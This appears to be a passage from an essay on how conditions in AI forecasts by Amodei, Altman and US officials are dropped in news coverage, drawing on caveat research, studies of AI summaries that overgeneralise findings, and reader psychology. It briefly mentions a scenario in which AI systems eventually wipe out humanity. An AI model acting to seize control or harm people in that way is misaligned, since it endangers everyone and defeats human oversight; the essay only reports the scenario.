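A reader who remembers only the medical part of Amodei's essay will overestimate his confidence. The wording also gets stronger within that part. Amodei first guesses that powerful AI "could" speed up major discoveries tenfold, then summarises this as a prediction that AI-enabled biology "will allow us" to compress a century of progress into a decade or less. The condition "if everything goes right" still applies, but he stated it much earlier, in the opening.

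In his introduction, Amodei writes that many of AI's benefits seem "inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". Quoting him without the parenthesis turns this into an unconditional promise. He knowingly gave up some hedging for detail because he thinks a concrete vision helps discussion more than "a highly hedged and abstract one". He closes by saying that he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic, and that reaching it would take enormous effort.

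Quartz opened its report on Amodei's essay by joking that Anthropic's AI was ready to solve all the world's problems "if the company can raise billions of dollars". The essay doesn't mention Anthropic's search for investors. Quartz then quoted Amodei's own condition, "if everything goes right", but dropped it in the next sentence, which reported him as writing that the world "will be much better than the world today thanks to AI". Amodei had called such a world "plausible if everything goes right". Quartz restored the uncertainty immediately afterward by quoting his doubt about whether such a world was realistic.

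A reporter can shorten a conditional claim a great deal without losing the condition, as Axios' *The AI manifesto is having a moment* (2024) shows. The article quoted Dario Amodei's picture of a world without disease or poverty, but replaced his words "even if everything in the preceding four sections goes well" with "best-case scenario". It also credited him with "a raft of scholarly caveats".

### "The Gentle Singularity"

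In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman suggests that developers first solve the alignment problem and "then focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated" in the hands of any person, company or country. Alignment, as he describes it, is a robust guarantee that AI systems will act on what people "collectively really want over the long-term". This requires people to work out what they want, as well as engineers to build systems that act on it.

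Altman makes alignment the first step on his path, but that step comes more than twenty paragraphs into the essay. By then he has written that intelligence and energy "are going to become wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that "we'll all get better stuff". He does put one condition next to the first promise, writing that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people can theoretically have anything else.

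In his defence, abundant intelligence doesn't depend on alignment, since companies could fill data centres with clever systems that nobody controls. He can therefore predict abundance without conditions and say separately what has to happen for people to benefit. But "we'll all get better stuff" already promises a benefit, several paragraphs before he mentions alignment.

Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can produce novel insights. The headline of Zeff's (2025) report, *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, keeps "will" but drops "likely", though "thinks" marks the claim as his opinion. TechRadar went further and told readers that AGI is "now inevitable". Altman never uses that word, but he does write that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. TechRadar went on to report that he puts alignment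 first. Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring* also treated the steps he proposes as work still to do, calling them simple to state and "monumentally difficult to execute".

Commentators who summarised the whole essay were more likely to leave out the condition, whatever they thought of Altman. James Pethokoukis, who favours rapid growth, summarised the message as "A wonderful future awaits, he says" in Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, and asked whether the timeline was too cheery. Ars Technica's hostile *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described the central thesis as "AI is all upside". This is too strong, since Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and says some things "will go really wrong".

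But the commentators may have summarised the essay's emphasis fairly, even if they got its content wrong. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi quotes Altman at length and still accuses him of trying to persuade people that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. If a writer gives the condition one item in a list and the good future most of the essay, even a careful reader may come away with only the good future.

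The essay also contains both parts of a motte and bailey, a bold claim and a careful one. Zeff calls it typical of Altman to hype the promise of AGI while "simultaneously downplaying its arrival". But to show that Altman uses the careful claim to deflect criticism, a critic would need to find an example of him retreating to it when questioned and then making the bold claim again.

### From curing disease to doubling lifespans

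In his essay, Amodei expects powerful AI to lead to reliable prevention and treatment of "nearly all" natural infectious disease. He says that eradicating these diseases everywhere would then depend on poverty and inequality, because the treatments have to reach the poorest countries. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach those countries within five to ten years. Quartz wrote that he believes AI "can eradicate disease". Its report kept the general condition, "if everything goes right", but left out the one about poverty, which is the one a government or charity could act on.

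His boldest medical claim is that people might live twice as long, to about 150. He repeated it on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025, where he guessed that biology could make 100 years of progress in five or ten "if we really get this AI stuff right". He thought a century of ordinary progress might well double the human lifespan, so if AI could speed up that progress, "we may be able to get that in five to ten years".

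The claim changed as it spread:

- PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* has no condition in its headline, but "if we really get this AI stuff right" is in the first sentence. The excerpt in Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025), a repost, therefore includes the condition too.
- Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* turned "may" into "will" and left out the "if". Its opening paragraph has the same unconditional claim. Amodei's full words come further down.
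- Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI would double human lifespan* took the story from Gizmodo and repeated the claim from its opening paragraph. It also credited the prediction to the whole company in its headline.
- TechSpot began by saying that Amodei claimed AI "will help double" lifespans.
- The World Economic Forum (2025), in a one-line summary of the panel, kept "could" and dropped the "if". It also widened "areas like biology" to "human progress in science".

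Gizmodo, Novyny.LIVE, TechSpot and the World Economic Forum all included the timeframe, five to ten years or "a decade", in the same headline or sentence that left out the condition, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. A prediction is more striking with a date and without a condition.

The position of the condition also seems to matter. The condition survived when people copied the opening of the PYMNTS report, but not when they copied the opening of Gizmodo's. These are only two chains, but they suggest an easy precaution, which is to open with a sentence that contains both the promise and its "if".

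Gizmodo called the prediction laughable rather than promoting it, and a bolder version is easier to ridicule. It quoted Amodei's remark that this is "not a very exact science", but treated it as a reason to dismiss the prediction. It also raised the serious objection that longevity researchers such as Jay Olshansky think life expectancy may have a hard ceiling. If they are right, lifespans may not double even if developers get everything right with AI. This objection is about P(good | C), so Gizmodo could also have raised it against the claim Amodei actually made.

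### What officials promise

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), three senior officials also promise that breakthroughs in medicine and other fields "will increase the standard of living for all Americans". Amodei had said that nobody should take fair access for granted, even in rich countries. But the officials don't cite him or Altman in their introduction, so this isn't evidence that they read a conditional claim and removed the condition, and their claim may have been unconditional from the start.

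In February, JD Vance, the US vice president, had told an international AI summit in Paris that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path" so that it "can be" a potent tool for creating jobs. That promise was conditional on government policy. Within half a minute he was saying, without any condition, that AI "will never replace human beings". Vance himself went from "can" to "will", as Bezos did on climate change.

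Vance attaches a condition to the new industrial revolution he hopes for. It "will never come to pass if overregulation deters innovators" from taking risks, he says in the Associated Press report carried by Value the Markets, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*. This makes light regulation necessary but not sufficient, since a country could have hardly any rules and still get AI systems that harm people. The condition is also hard to check because Vance doesn't say how much regulation is too much, so if the revolution fails to arrive, somebody can always blame whatever rules were in force.

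The speech pleased people who already wanted fewer conditions on technology. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a same-day response from the R Street Institute, a think tank, praised it as a vision of "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try new technologies without first getting approval. The response also quoted with approval Vance's refusal to dwell on AI safety, so R Street had no safety condition to drop.

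News reports mostly made small changes to JD Vance's claims. TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans* dropped his "we believe" from the headline's claim that AI "will" make people more free, but kept it in the text. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* (2025) changed "one of the most promising technologies" to the most promising. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) added a warning from critics, absent from Vance's remarks, that the dispute over AI could end in lasting progress or in humanity's downfall.

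The Action Plan's main promise is conditional on "Winning the AI race", which the White House writes "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing". This treats winning as sufficient for those benefits. Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, but he says that "even if all that goes well", people would still have to defend democracy within each country and find a way to live once machines do most of the work. A country that won the race with a misaligned system would also gain little from winning.

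The plan has sections on understanding and controlling AI systems, on testing them and on biosecurity, and its introduction calls for "constant vigilance" against misuse and unforeseen dangers. But the officials don't make the golden age depend on any of this work. Congress treated nanotechnology similarly in 2003, when it funded research on the risks without making development wait for the results.

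The officials promise that AI will complement Americans' work instead of "replacing it". A few pages later, they ask government statisticians to study job displacement and want a new research hub to plan for a range of possible effects. They also call for "a serious workforce response". They evidently think the result for workers depends partly on what the government does, but they leave that condition out of the promise.

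When the White House shortened the golden-age sentence for its website, it kept the condition about winning. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) dropped this condition, reporting that "the plan would usher in" the golden age and implying that the plan alone would be enough. Computer Weekly's *US seeks 'unquestioned' AI dominance* was more cautious than the original, calling the golden age "potential".

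In September 2026, the same month Amodei called for developers to pace AI, President Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" it. This is a promise about what he will do, so it can't be a forecast that has lost its condition. Taken literally, "never" means that no accident or test result could persuade him to stifle AI. But "stifle" is about as vague as Vance's "excessive", so Trump could sign a safety law and say that it doesn't stifle anything.

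### Do warnings lose their conditions too?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a title that leaves out the conditions about methods and understanding. Shortening the claim further, to "AI will kill everyone", also removes the condition they most want people to act on, because they are asking governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

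*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, the leading AI company keeps racing and its systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, although a small group ends up with enormous power. People who say that *AI 2027* predicts extinction are reporting only one ending and leaving out the decision that leads to it.

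Headlines can also leave out hope, as the coverage of Amodei's warning shows. In January 2026 he published a long essay on AI's dangers as a sequel to "Machines of Loving Grace". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it "Anthropic's warning to the world" in a headline, and reported lower down that Amodei "insists he's optimistic" that humans will get through the transition. The headline is fair enough, since he wrote the essay partly to jar people. According to Fortune (2026), other headlines "inevitably focused" on his prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear within one to five years. Fortune explained the reasoning they left out. Amodei expects AI as capable as people within two years, but he puts the loss at only half because he thinks the technology will take a while to spread.

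Reporters and readers seem to have kept the more startling part of each claim, whether it was the doubled lifespan or the lost jobs. If so, they can drop a condition without favouring AI's supporters or its critics, and warnings are about as likely as promises to lose their conditions. The gray goo scenario that frightened Houston schoolchildren had also lost most of Drexler's advice on how to prevent it.

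Losing the condition may affect promises and warnings differently, though. It gives people a reason to relax about a promised benefit or to despair about a predicted harm, and either way they lose sight of what they could do. A warning that has lost its condition can also look false because people heeded it, as with the ozone layer.

### How far chosen examples can show a pattern

All this shows that conditions sometimes disappear, and it gives some idea of where. It can't show how often. Suppose a claim gets 100 news reports and only 5% of them drop the condition. Anyone who searches all 100 will find about five, which is enough to fill a page with striking examples, while the other 95 reports got it right. More generally, if a share p of reports drop the condition, and reports are independent, the chance of finding at least one in n reports is

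$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of headlines are bad, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 is over 99%. So finding a few bad headlines is almost no evidence that they are common.

News reports aren't always independent of one another. Novyny.LIVE took its story from Gizmodo, so their two versions of the lifespan claim count as one mistake. Deciding whether a report has lost a condition also takes judgment, and two careful people could sort the same headlines differently. "Would double" is the ordinary way to report that a speaker said "will double", so "would" need not signal a condition. A headline with "sees" or "thinks" in it at least marks the claim as an opinion.

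For a better test, researchers would list all the reports on a claim, pick some at random, and set the rules for judging them before anyone reads one. With about 100 independent reports, they could estimate the share that omit the condition, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. To find out whether reports lose conditions more often than other details, the same readers would also have to record how often those other details survive, such as the five-to-ten-year timeframe in Amodei's prediction.

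## Do caveats survive press releases, news reports and AI summaries?

Researchers at Cardiff University have systematically counted caveats about evidence in health news, such as a warning that a study can't show cause and effect. Readers can usually check these stories against a scientific paper. Such caveats differ from the conditions attached to a predicted future, but the people who write press releases, headlines and news reports can leave out either kind.

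### Caveats in health news

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases from journals and universities with the 1,250 news stories that followed. The study looked for caveats about health advice and about cause and effect. For example, people with high vitamin D levels get less bowel cancer, but a careful press release adds that vitamin D may not be the reason, because those people may just be healthier in general.

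| Subject of the caveat | Releases with a caveat | Stories with a caveat, if the release had one | Stories with a caveat, if the release had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 15% | 47% | 8.5% |
| Cause and effect | 14% | 46% | 10% |

In their abstract, Sumner and colleagues summarise this with odds ratios of 9.6 for advice and 9.5 for cause and effect. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so for advice the ratio is

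$$\frac{0.47/0.53}{0.085/0.915}\approx 9.5$$

The same calculation for cause and effect gives an odds ratio of about 7.7. The paper's results section reports 7.6, so the 9.5 in the abstract looks like an error. Odds ratios also sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. By percentage, a story was about five times as likely to contain a caveat if the release had one, not nine or ten times.

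Reporters dropped more than half of the caveats they received, but they received very few. Stories included a caveat about cause and effect 46% of the time when the press release had one, 10% of the time when it didn't, and 18% of the time overall. These figures imply that roughly 22% of stories came from releases with a caveat. If reporters had copied every one of those caveats, about 30% of stories would have had one. If every release had contained a caveat and reporters had still kept 46% of them, 46% of stories would have had one. Adding caveats to press releases could therefore have put them in more stories than copying the existing ones more faithfully.

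That calculation assumes that caveats in releases cause caveats in the news. They may not, because a cautious scientist might put a caveat in the release and also tell reporters about it directly. Sumner and colleagues also warn that reporters might ignore caveats more often if they became common.

### A randomised trial

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested cause and effect directly with a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For one group of drafts, they suggested matching the main claim to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study had only observed people. For a second group, they suggested stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a fourth got a trivial edit, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press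 offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories.

The researchers analysed the explicit sentence in two ways. One, the "as-treated" analysis, sorts stories by whether the final release contained the sentence. When it did, 20% of stories had something equivalent, compared with under 1% when it didn't. But press offices decided which releases ended up with the sentence, so this comparison is no longer randomised. An office may have accepted it mainly for studies by cautious scientists, whose caution also reached reporters in other ways. The result therefore doesn't establish that the sentence caused the difference.

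The "intention-to-treat" analysis compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, whatever the press offices did. In this analysis, 15% of stories had the caveat in the groups where the researchers had suggested it, compared with 10% in the others. Chance could easily explain this difference.

The groups were too similar for a clear answer. Press offices refused 45 of the 111 suggested sentences, and some releases in the other groups had a caveat anyway. Adams and colleagues estimate that 40% of releases had a caveat in the groups with the suggestion and 17% in the groups without it, a gap of 23 percentage points. If including the sentence in a release raises the chance of a caveat in each story by about 20 points, the randomly assigned groups should differ by about 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 points, and they differed by 5. The weak result is therefore roughly what one would expect if the strong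 one were causal, but it is also compatible with no effect.

Even on the more favourable analysis, four in five stories omitted the caveat, although the press office had written it in plain English. This is a worse rate than the 46% in the earlier study, but the trial counted only statements about whether a study could show cause and effect, which news stories had hardly ever included before.

Caution survived more often when it was inside the main claim. Among stories about observational studies, 64% made a cautious main claim when the release did, and 34% did even when it didn't. For headlines, the figures were 56% and 23%. These are again as-treated results. Between the randomly assigned groups, there was a small but statistically significant improvement in the share of headlines that matched the evidence, from 52% to 56%. An editor short of space can delete a separate caveat without changing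 the rest of the story, but removing "may" from the main claim means rewriting the claim. In the reports about doubled lifespans, the "if" likewise survived copying when it was in the opening sentence.

### Do caveats put people off?

Press officers might leave caveats out for fear of losing coverage. In the 2016 study, 63% of releases with a caveat about cause and effect got into the news, compared with 47% of those without. The trial found no significant difference in coverage between its randomly assigned groups. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) mentions one study that found slightly less coverage for releases with caveats, but that study, like the 2016 study, was correlational.

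Bott and colleagues ran experiments in which people read short science stories and immediately answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100. A general caveat, that the scientists wanted more research, lowered ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points, and a more specific caveat lowered them by 19. Ratings of how interesting the story was changed by less than half a point. In a later experiment, readers rated appealing stories 10 points above dull ones, so they weren't just giving every story the same score for interest.

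The researchers also set up a mock newsroom, where 29 journalism students chose which of a set of press releases deserved a story. Caveats made no detectable difference to their choices. Of the 323 reasons the students gave for their decisions on releases with caveats, only 17 concerned the caveat. They cared much more about whether the topic was new and how many people it would interest. Working editors might choose differently, and 29 students are too few to rule out a small effect, but the experiment gives little support to the fear that caveats make journalists reject a story.

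### AI summaries

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a paper may never see a press release or a news story. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these things:

- described a whole category, such as "patients with diabetes", without limiting the claim to the people studied
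- used the present tense, as in "the drug lowers blood pressure", where the original might have "lowered"
- recommended an action

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks at two doses. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B turned this into a claim that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes, omitting the time limit, the doses and the comparison with a placebo.

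The most quoted result is that some models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. This range covers three of the ten models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B). Each figure is the number of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the number of abstracts that already had one. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with 93 of LLaMA's summaries under one set of instructions, which gives 73%. For the Claude models, the figure ranged from −1% to 20%, where −1% means that one fewer summary than abstract had a broad conclusion.

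Asking the models not to introduce inaccuracies mostly made things worse. DeepSeek's figure rose from 26% to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's from 45% to 60%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Human experts who summarised medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles did. When three of the AI models summarised the same articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the experts' summaries. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a university publicity office might have done no better than the AI.

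Peters and Chin-Yee counted broad summaries, not lost caveats. A summary could keep every caveat and still count as broad for reporting that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats instead of "did not". People often report findings in the present tense, so 73% is probably higher than the share of summaries that would seriously mislead anyone. But a summary could also lose an important caveat without becoming broad in any of the three ways.

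The tests ended in March 2025, and there is no known comparable test of models released in 2026. The results also don't show a trend reliable enough to extend to those models. Newer models generally did worse than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5, one of the newest, did better than most others of its generation.

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested a single AI model on papers from a few journals, all from one publisher. The model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it had the abstract than when it had the discussion section, though only in some fields. Scientists often put their doubts in the discussion, so a chatbot that can get only the abstract has fewer caveats to pass on.

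Abstracts may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine learning abstracts after AI writing tools arrived, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "prove" and "show" hardly changed. The cause could be researchers using AI to polish their abstracts, or a change in what the field publishes.

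### The certainty trough

Reporters may also drop a caveat because they don't share the doubt behind it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and others came to trust nuclear missile guidance systems. In a later chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he asked how close knowledge of a technology affects people's confidence in it. He thought it was too simple to expect the people closest to it to be the most confident and those who know nothing about it to be afraid.

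In the usual account of the trough, the people who build a system know its faults and have doubts about it. Supporters who rely on the system but did not build it are the most certain that it works. People who distrust the builders, or who back a rival technology, are the least certain. The trough is named for the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the builders.

The AI case partly fits MacKenzie's curve. White House officials promised AI's benefits with fewer conditions than Amodei, whose company builds the systems. But Altman's company builds them too, and he predicted abundant intelligence and energy outright. Companies that need investors have a reason to sound surer than their engineers feel. MacKenzie presented the curve as a schematic summary of a pattern found in several studies, so it can't predict how confident any particular person will be. It also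 doesn't show who is right, since builders may worry about faults that rarely matter in use.

If the trough does apply to AI, a condition can stop mattering even when nobody drops it. A supporter could faithfully repeat that AI will end most infectious disease if developers solve alignment, but feel certain that they will solve it. That supporter has raised P(C), the chance that the condition holds, to nearly 1, and someone who only counted surviving "ifs" would miss the change.

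### From evidence to conditions

Adams and colleagues expected their conclusions to apply to other caveats about the strength of evidence, though they hadn't tested this. Applying them to conditions attached to claims about the future goes a step further. Reporters probably still depend on the text they're given in these cases, because they have little time. An advocate who leaves the condition out of the press release therefore can't count on a reporter to add it. But much of the news about AI comes directly from essays and interviews, where the advocate's own opening paragraph may matter more than any press release.

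The Cardiff findings about "may" don't show that conditions survive, because a headline could pass the Cardiff test for caution and still omit the condition. The researchers rightly counted "wine may increase cancer risk" as a cautious claim, since the caveat was there to make readers less sure. "AI may end most infectious disease" also makes readers less sure, but it leaves out alignment, so they don't learn what somebody has to do for that to happen.

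Bott and colleagues found that even a meaningless caveat can make readers more cautious. After a story about testosterone and empathy, some people read that "one caveat" was that the hormone also increased activity in a certain part of the brain, which doesn't limit the finding. Across the stories, sentences like this lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 6 points, so readers were responding partly to the announcement of a caveat, regardless of its content. This helps scientists whose caveats are too technical for most people, but readers still need to understand a condition for it to be useful.

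Better evidence can also make a caveat about evidence unnecessary. If a later trial proved that wine causes cancer, nobody would need the warning that an earlier study couldn't prove it. But better evidence that aligned AI could end most infectious disease wouldn't remove the condition that the AI be aligned, because developers would still have to meet it.

In these studies, the details most like conditions are the kind that the dulaglutide summary left out. "Over 26 weeks, at these doses" describes the circumstances in which the drug worked, much as "if developers solve alignment" describes those in which AI would. A model that omits the first might well omit the second. Researchers could test this by having current models summarise essays like Amodei's and counting the conditions that remain. The 26–73% range does not estimate how many would be lost.

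## Do readers keep the conditions in mind?

Readers can forget a condition even when the text states it. No known experiment has tested whether people who read a hopeful scenario about AI later remember what it depended on. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments on elections, news stories, fiction and diets, and from a long dispute about a climate scenario.

The closest experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), is about climate change. It randomly assigned some participants to read a message from a person or a child in the future, describing one future in which society acts on climate change and one in which it doesn't. Compared with a control group, these readers felt better about the good future but thought it less likely, by 0.42 points after the person's message and 0.30 after the child's. Their estimate of the bad future's likelihood hardly changed.

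Perhaps the readers noticed that the good future depended on society acting, and doubted that society would act. They would then be assigning a lower P(C), the chance that the condition holds. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the bad future alone may have lowered people's hopes. No group read about the good future without its condition, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

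### What readers notice straight away

People notice caution in a text when asked about it immediately. Bott and colleagues found that readers thought scientists less confident when a news story had a caveat. They also asked 99 other people to rate how cautious the scientists were. The average rating out of 100 was 41 without a caveat, 57 with a general one and 62 with a specific one. The researchers found no clear evidence that the effect depended on education, and caveats didn't make the stories seem harder to understand.

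Readers also distinguish between some of the words that weaken a claim. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes experiments in which people judged how strongly headlines claimed that one thing causes another. They treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, and as much weaker than a plain causal claim, but they read "can make" as only a little weaker than "makes". If people read forecasts in the same way, "AI can end most infectious disease" will sound closer to a promise than "AI could end most infectious disease", although both mean only that it is possible.

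Other details seem to have little effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey experiment in which people read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a late one. They may have ignored the date, or noticed it and kept their existing opinion. A test of whether readers keep conditions in mind would be ambiguous in the same way unless it also measured what they remembered.

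### Imagining a future

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but it didn't change how many wins they predicted. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference.

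Carroll attributed the finding to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the finding in 1982 to events in people's own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested. They also sent students to homes in Tempe, Arizona, to talk about cable television. Some householders heard about its benefits, while others imagined enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second.

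No direct replication of Carroll's experiments is known. The evidence for related effects is better, though it comes from studies of words and childhood memories rather than forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, found that people overestimate how many English words begin with certain letters, because such words are easier to think of than words with the same letter in third place. A 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants found the same error, with an effect of half a standard deviation. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, a registered report (a study whose plan other scientists review before it begins), tested whether imagining a childhood event makes people believe more strongly that it happened. Its measure of inflated belief averaged 0.74 for events that people had imagined and 0.18 for events they hadn't.

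The effect can also reverse. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues, including Cialdini, told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Trying to imagine the disease made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

People find good futures with AI hard to picture. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. The students described bad futures vividly, and about a third used a film title as shorthand ("Like the Matrix!"). Their descriptions of good futures were short and abstract. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. A detailed hopeful scenario might make a good future easier to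 imagine, and so make it seem more likely. But asking readers to imagine AI going well, without giving them any details, could make it seem less likely.

Vicsek and Pinter also give a reason not to exaggerate the influence of imagination. They asked the students separately what they could imagine and what they expected, and the answers mostly differed. The students did not usually take films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the problems in them might occur. Readers can likewise enjoy a description of 2045 without expecting it to come true.

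Working on a story about a future may also change how near that future feels. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants used suggestions from AI to work on stories about science funding cuts and satellite cybersecurity. According to the paper's subtitle, such personalised stories "make distant policy risks feel close". Entrants to a worldbuilding contest similarly work on stories about a good future, which may come to feel closer to them too, although a future can feel close without seeming likely.

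### When the condition makes the story more convincing

When an advocate explains exactly how a good future comes about, readers may become more confident that it will, because a good explanation makes an outcome easier to believe. The advocate might have expected the explanation to make them more cautious.

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a study of 115 professional forecasters. Half of them estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable, since it includes the first. But the average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the first event and 0.47% for the second, in which the invasion supplied a reason for the break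 in relations.

Other researchers have reproduced this kind of error many times, mostly with a puzzle about a woman called Linda. People judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that part of the result comes from how people understand the word "probable". Far fewer people make the mistake when they estimate how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

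Whether this applies to a condition depends on how the writer presents it. Readers can reasonably give "If developers solve alignment, AI will end most infectious disease" a higher probability than the same promise without the "if". "In 2036 researchers solve alignment, and by 2045 AI has ended most infectious disease" is a forecast of two events. Adding the first event cannot make the forecast more probable, but it can make it seem more likely by supplying a cause, as the invasion of Poland did. A contest timeline adds events this way for every year up to 2045, so it may make readers overconfident even though it states the condition.

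There is similar evidence from statistics teaching. Leslie Myint, Jeffrey Leek and Leah Jager ran a randomised study, quoted by the legal blog Schachtman Law, in which students on a large online course read a description of a data analysis that didn't establish cause and effect. Adding an explanation of why the result might have occurred increased the share of students who read the analysis as causal by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 12.8% to 17.5%). The researchers found the same in a second course. They write in their published paper, *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, that a result seems more realistic if you can explain it.

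However, Carroll's students were no more confident when they explained the event than when they only imagined it. Imagining an election victory may already involve thinking about how it could happen. Someone who reads only that AI will end infectious disease may not think about how that would happen, so an explanation could make them more confident.

### Weeks later

A reader who takes in the condition today may forget it by the time it matters. Psychologists have studied a related problem since the 1940s called the sleeper effect, in which a message that people at first discount becomes more persuasive later.

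In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published an experiment in which students read articles on several topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it credited to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. At first, the trusted sources changed more minds, but four weeks later that advantage had disappeared. In a 1953 follow-up, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some students who the speaker had been, and the advantage came back. So the students had stopped using the source when they gave their opinions, rather than simply forgetting it.

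The effect has a mixed record. In 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald reported repeated failures to produce it and asked whether psychologists should abandon it. By 1988 a team led by Anthony Pratkanis, which included Greenwald, could produce it fairly reliably by giving people the message first and the reason to doubt it afterward. In a 2004 meta-analysis, G. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion grew over time mainly when both the message and the reason to doubt it had made a strong first impression. It also grew more when the reason came last, and when people were able and motivated to think about the message.

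Altman discussed alignment more than twenty paragraphs into "The Gentle Singularity", after most of the promises. If conditions work like reasons to discount a message, readers are most likely to forget them when they come after the message, as they mostly do here. But a condition may be easier to remember than a reason to discount, such as an unreliable source, because it is part of the claim itself.

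Bott and colleagues raise a similar worry about caveats, which usually come at the end of a news story. In a well-known type of experiment, people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire, and then that the closet was empty. Many still mention the cylinders when asked about the cause. A reader who has pictured a world without disease might likewise struggle to add the condition "if alignment works" afterwards.

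Stories have a further advantage over arguments. In four experiments published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had students read a story about a psychiatric patient who murders a girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed students were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for example about restricting psychiatric patients' freedom. Absorbed readers also found fewer passages that rang false. Telling students that the story was fiction rather than fact made no clear difference, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on the label "not a prediction". But people who already agree with a story may become more absorbed in it, so these results don't prove that absorption changes beliefs.

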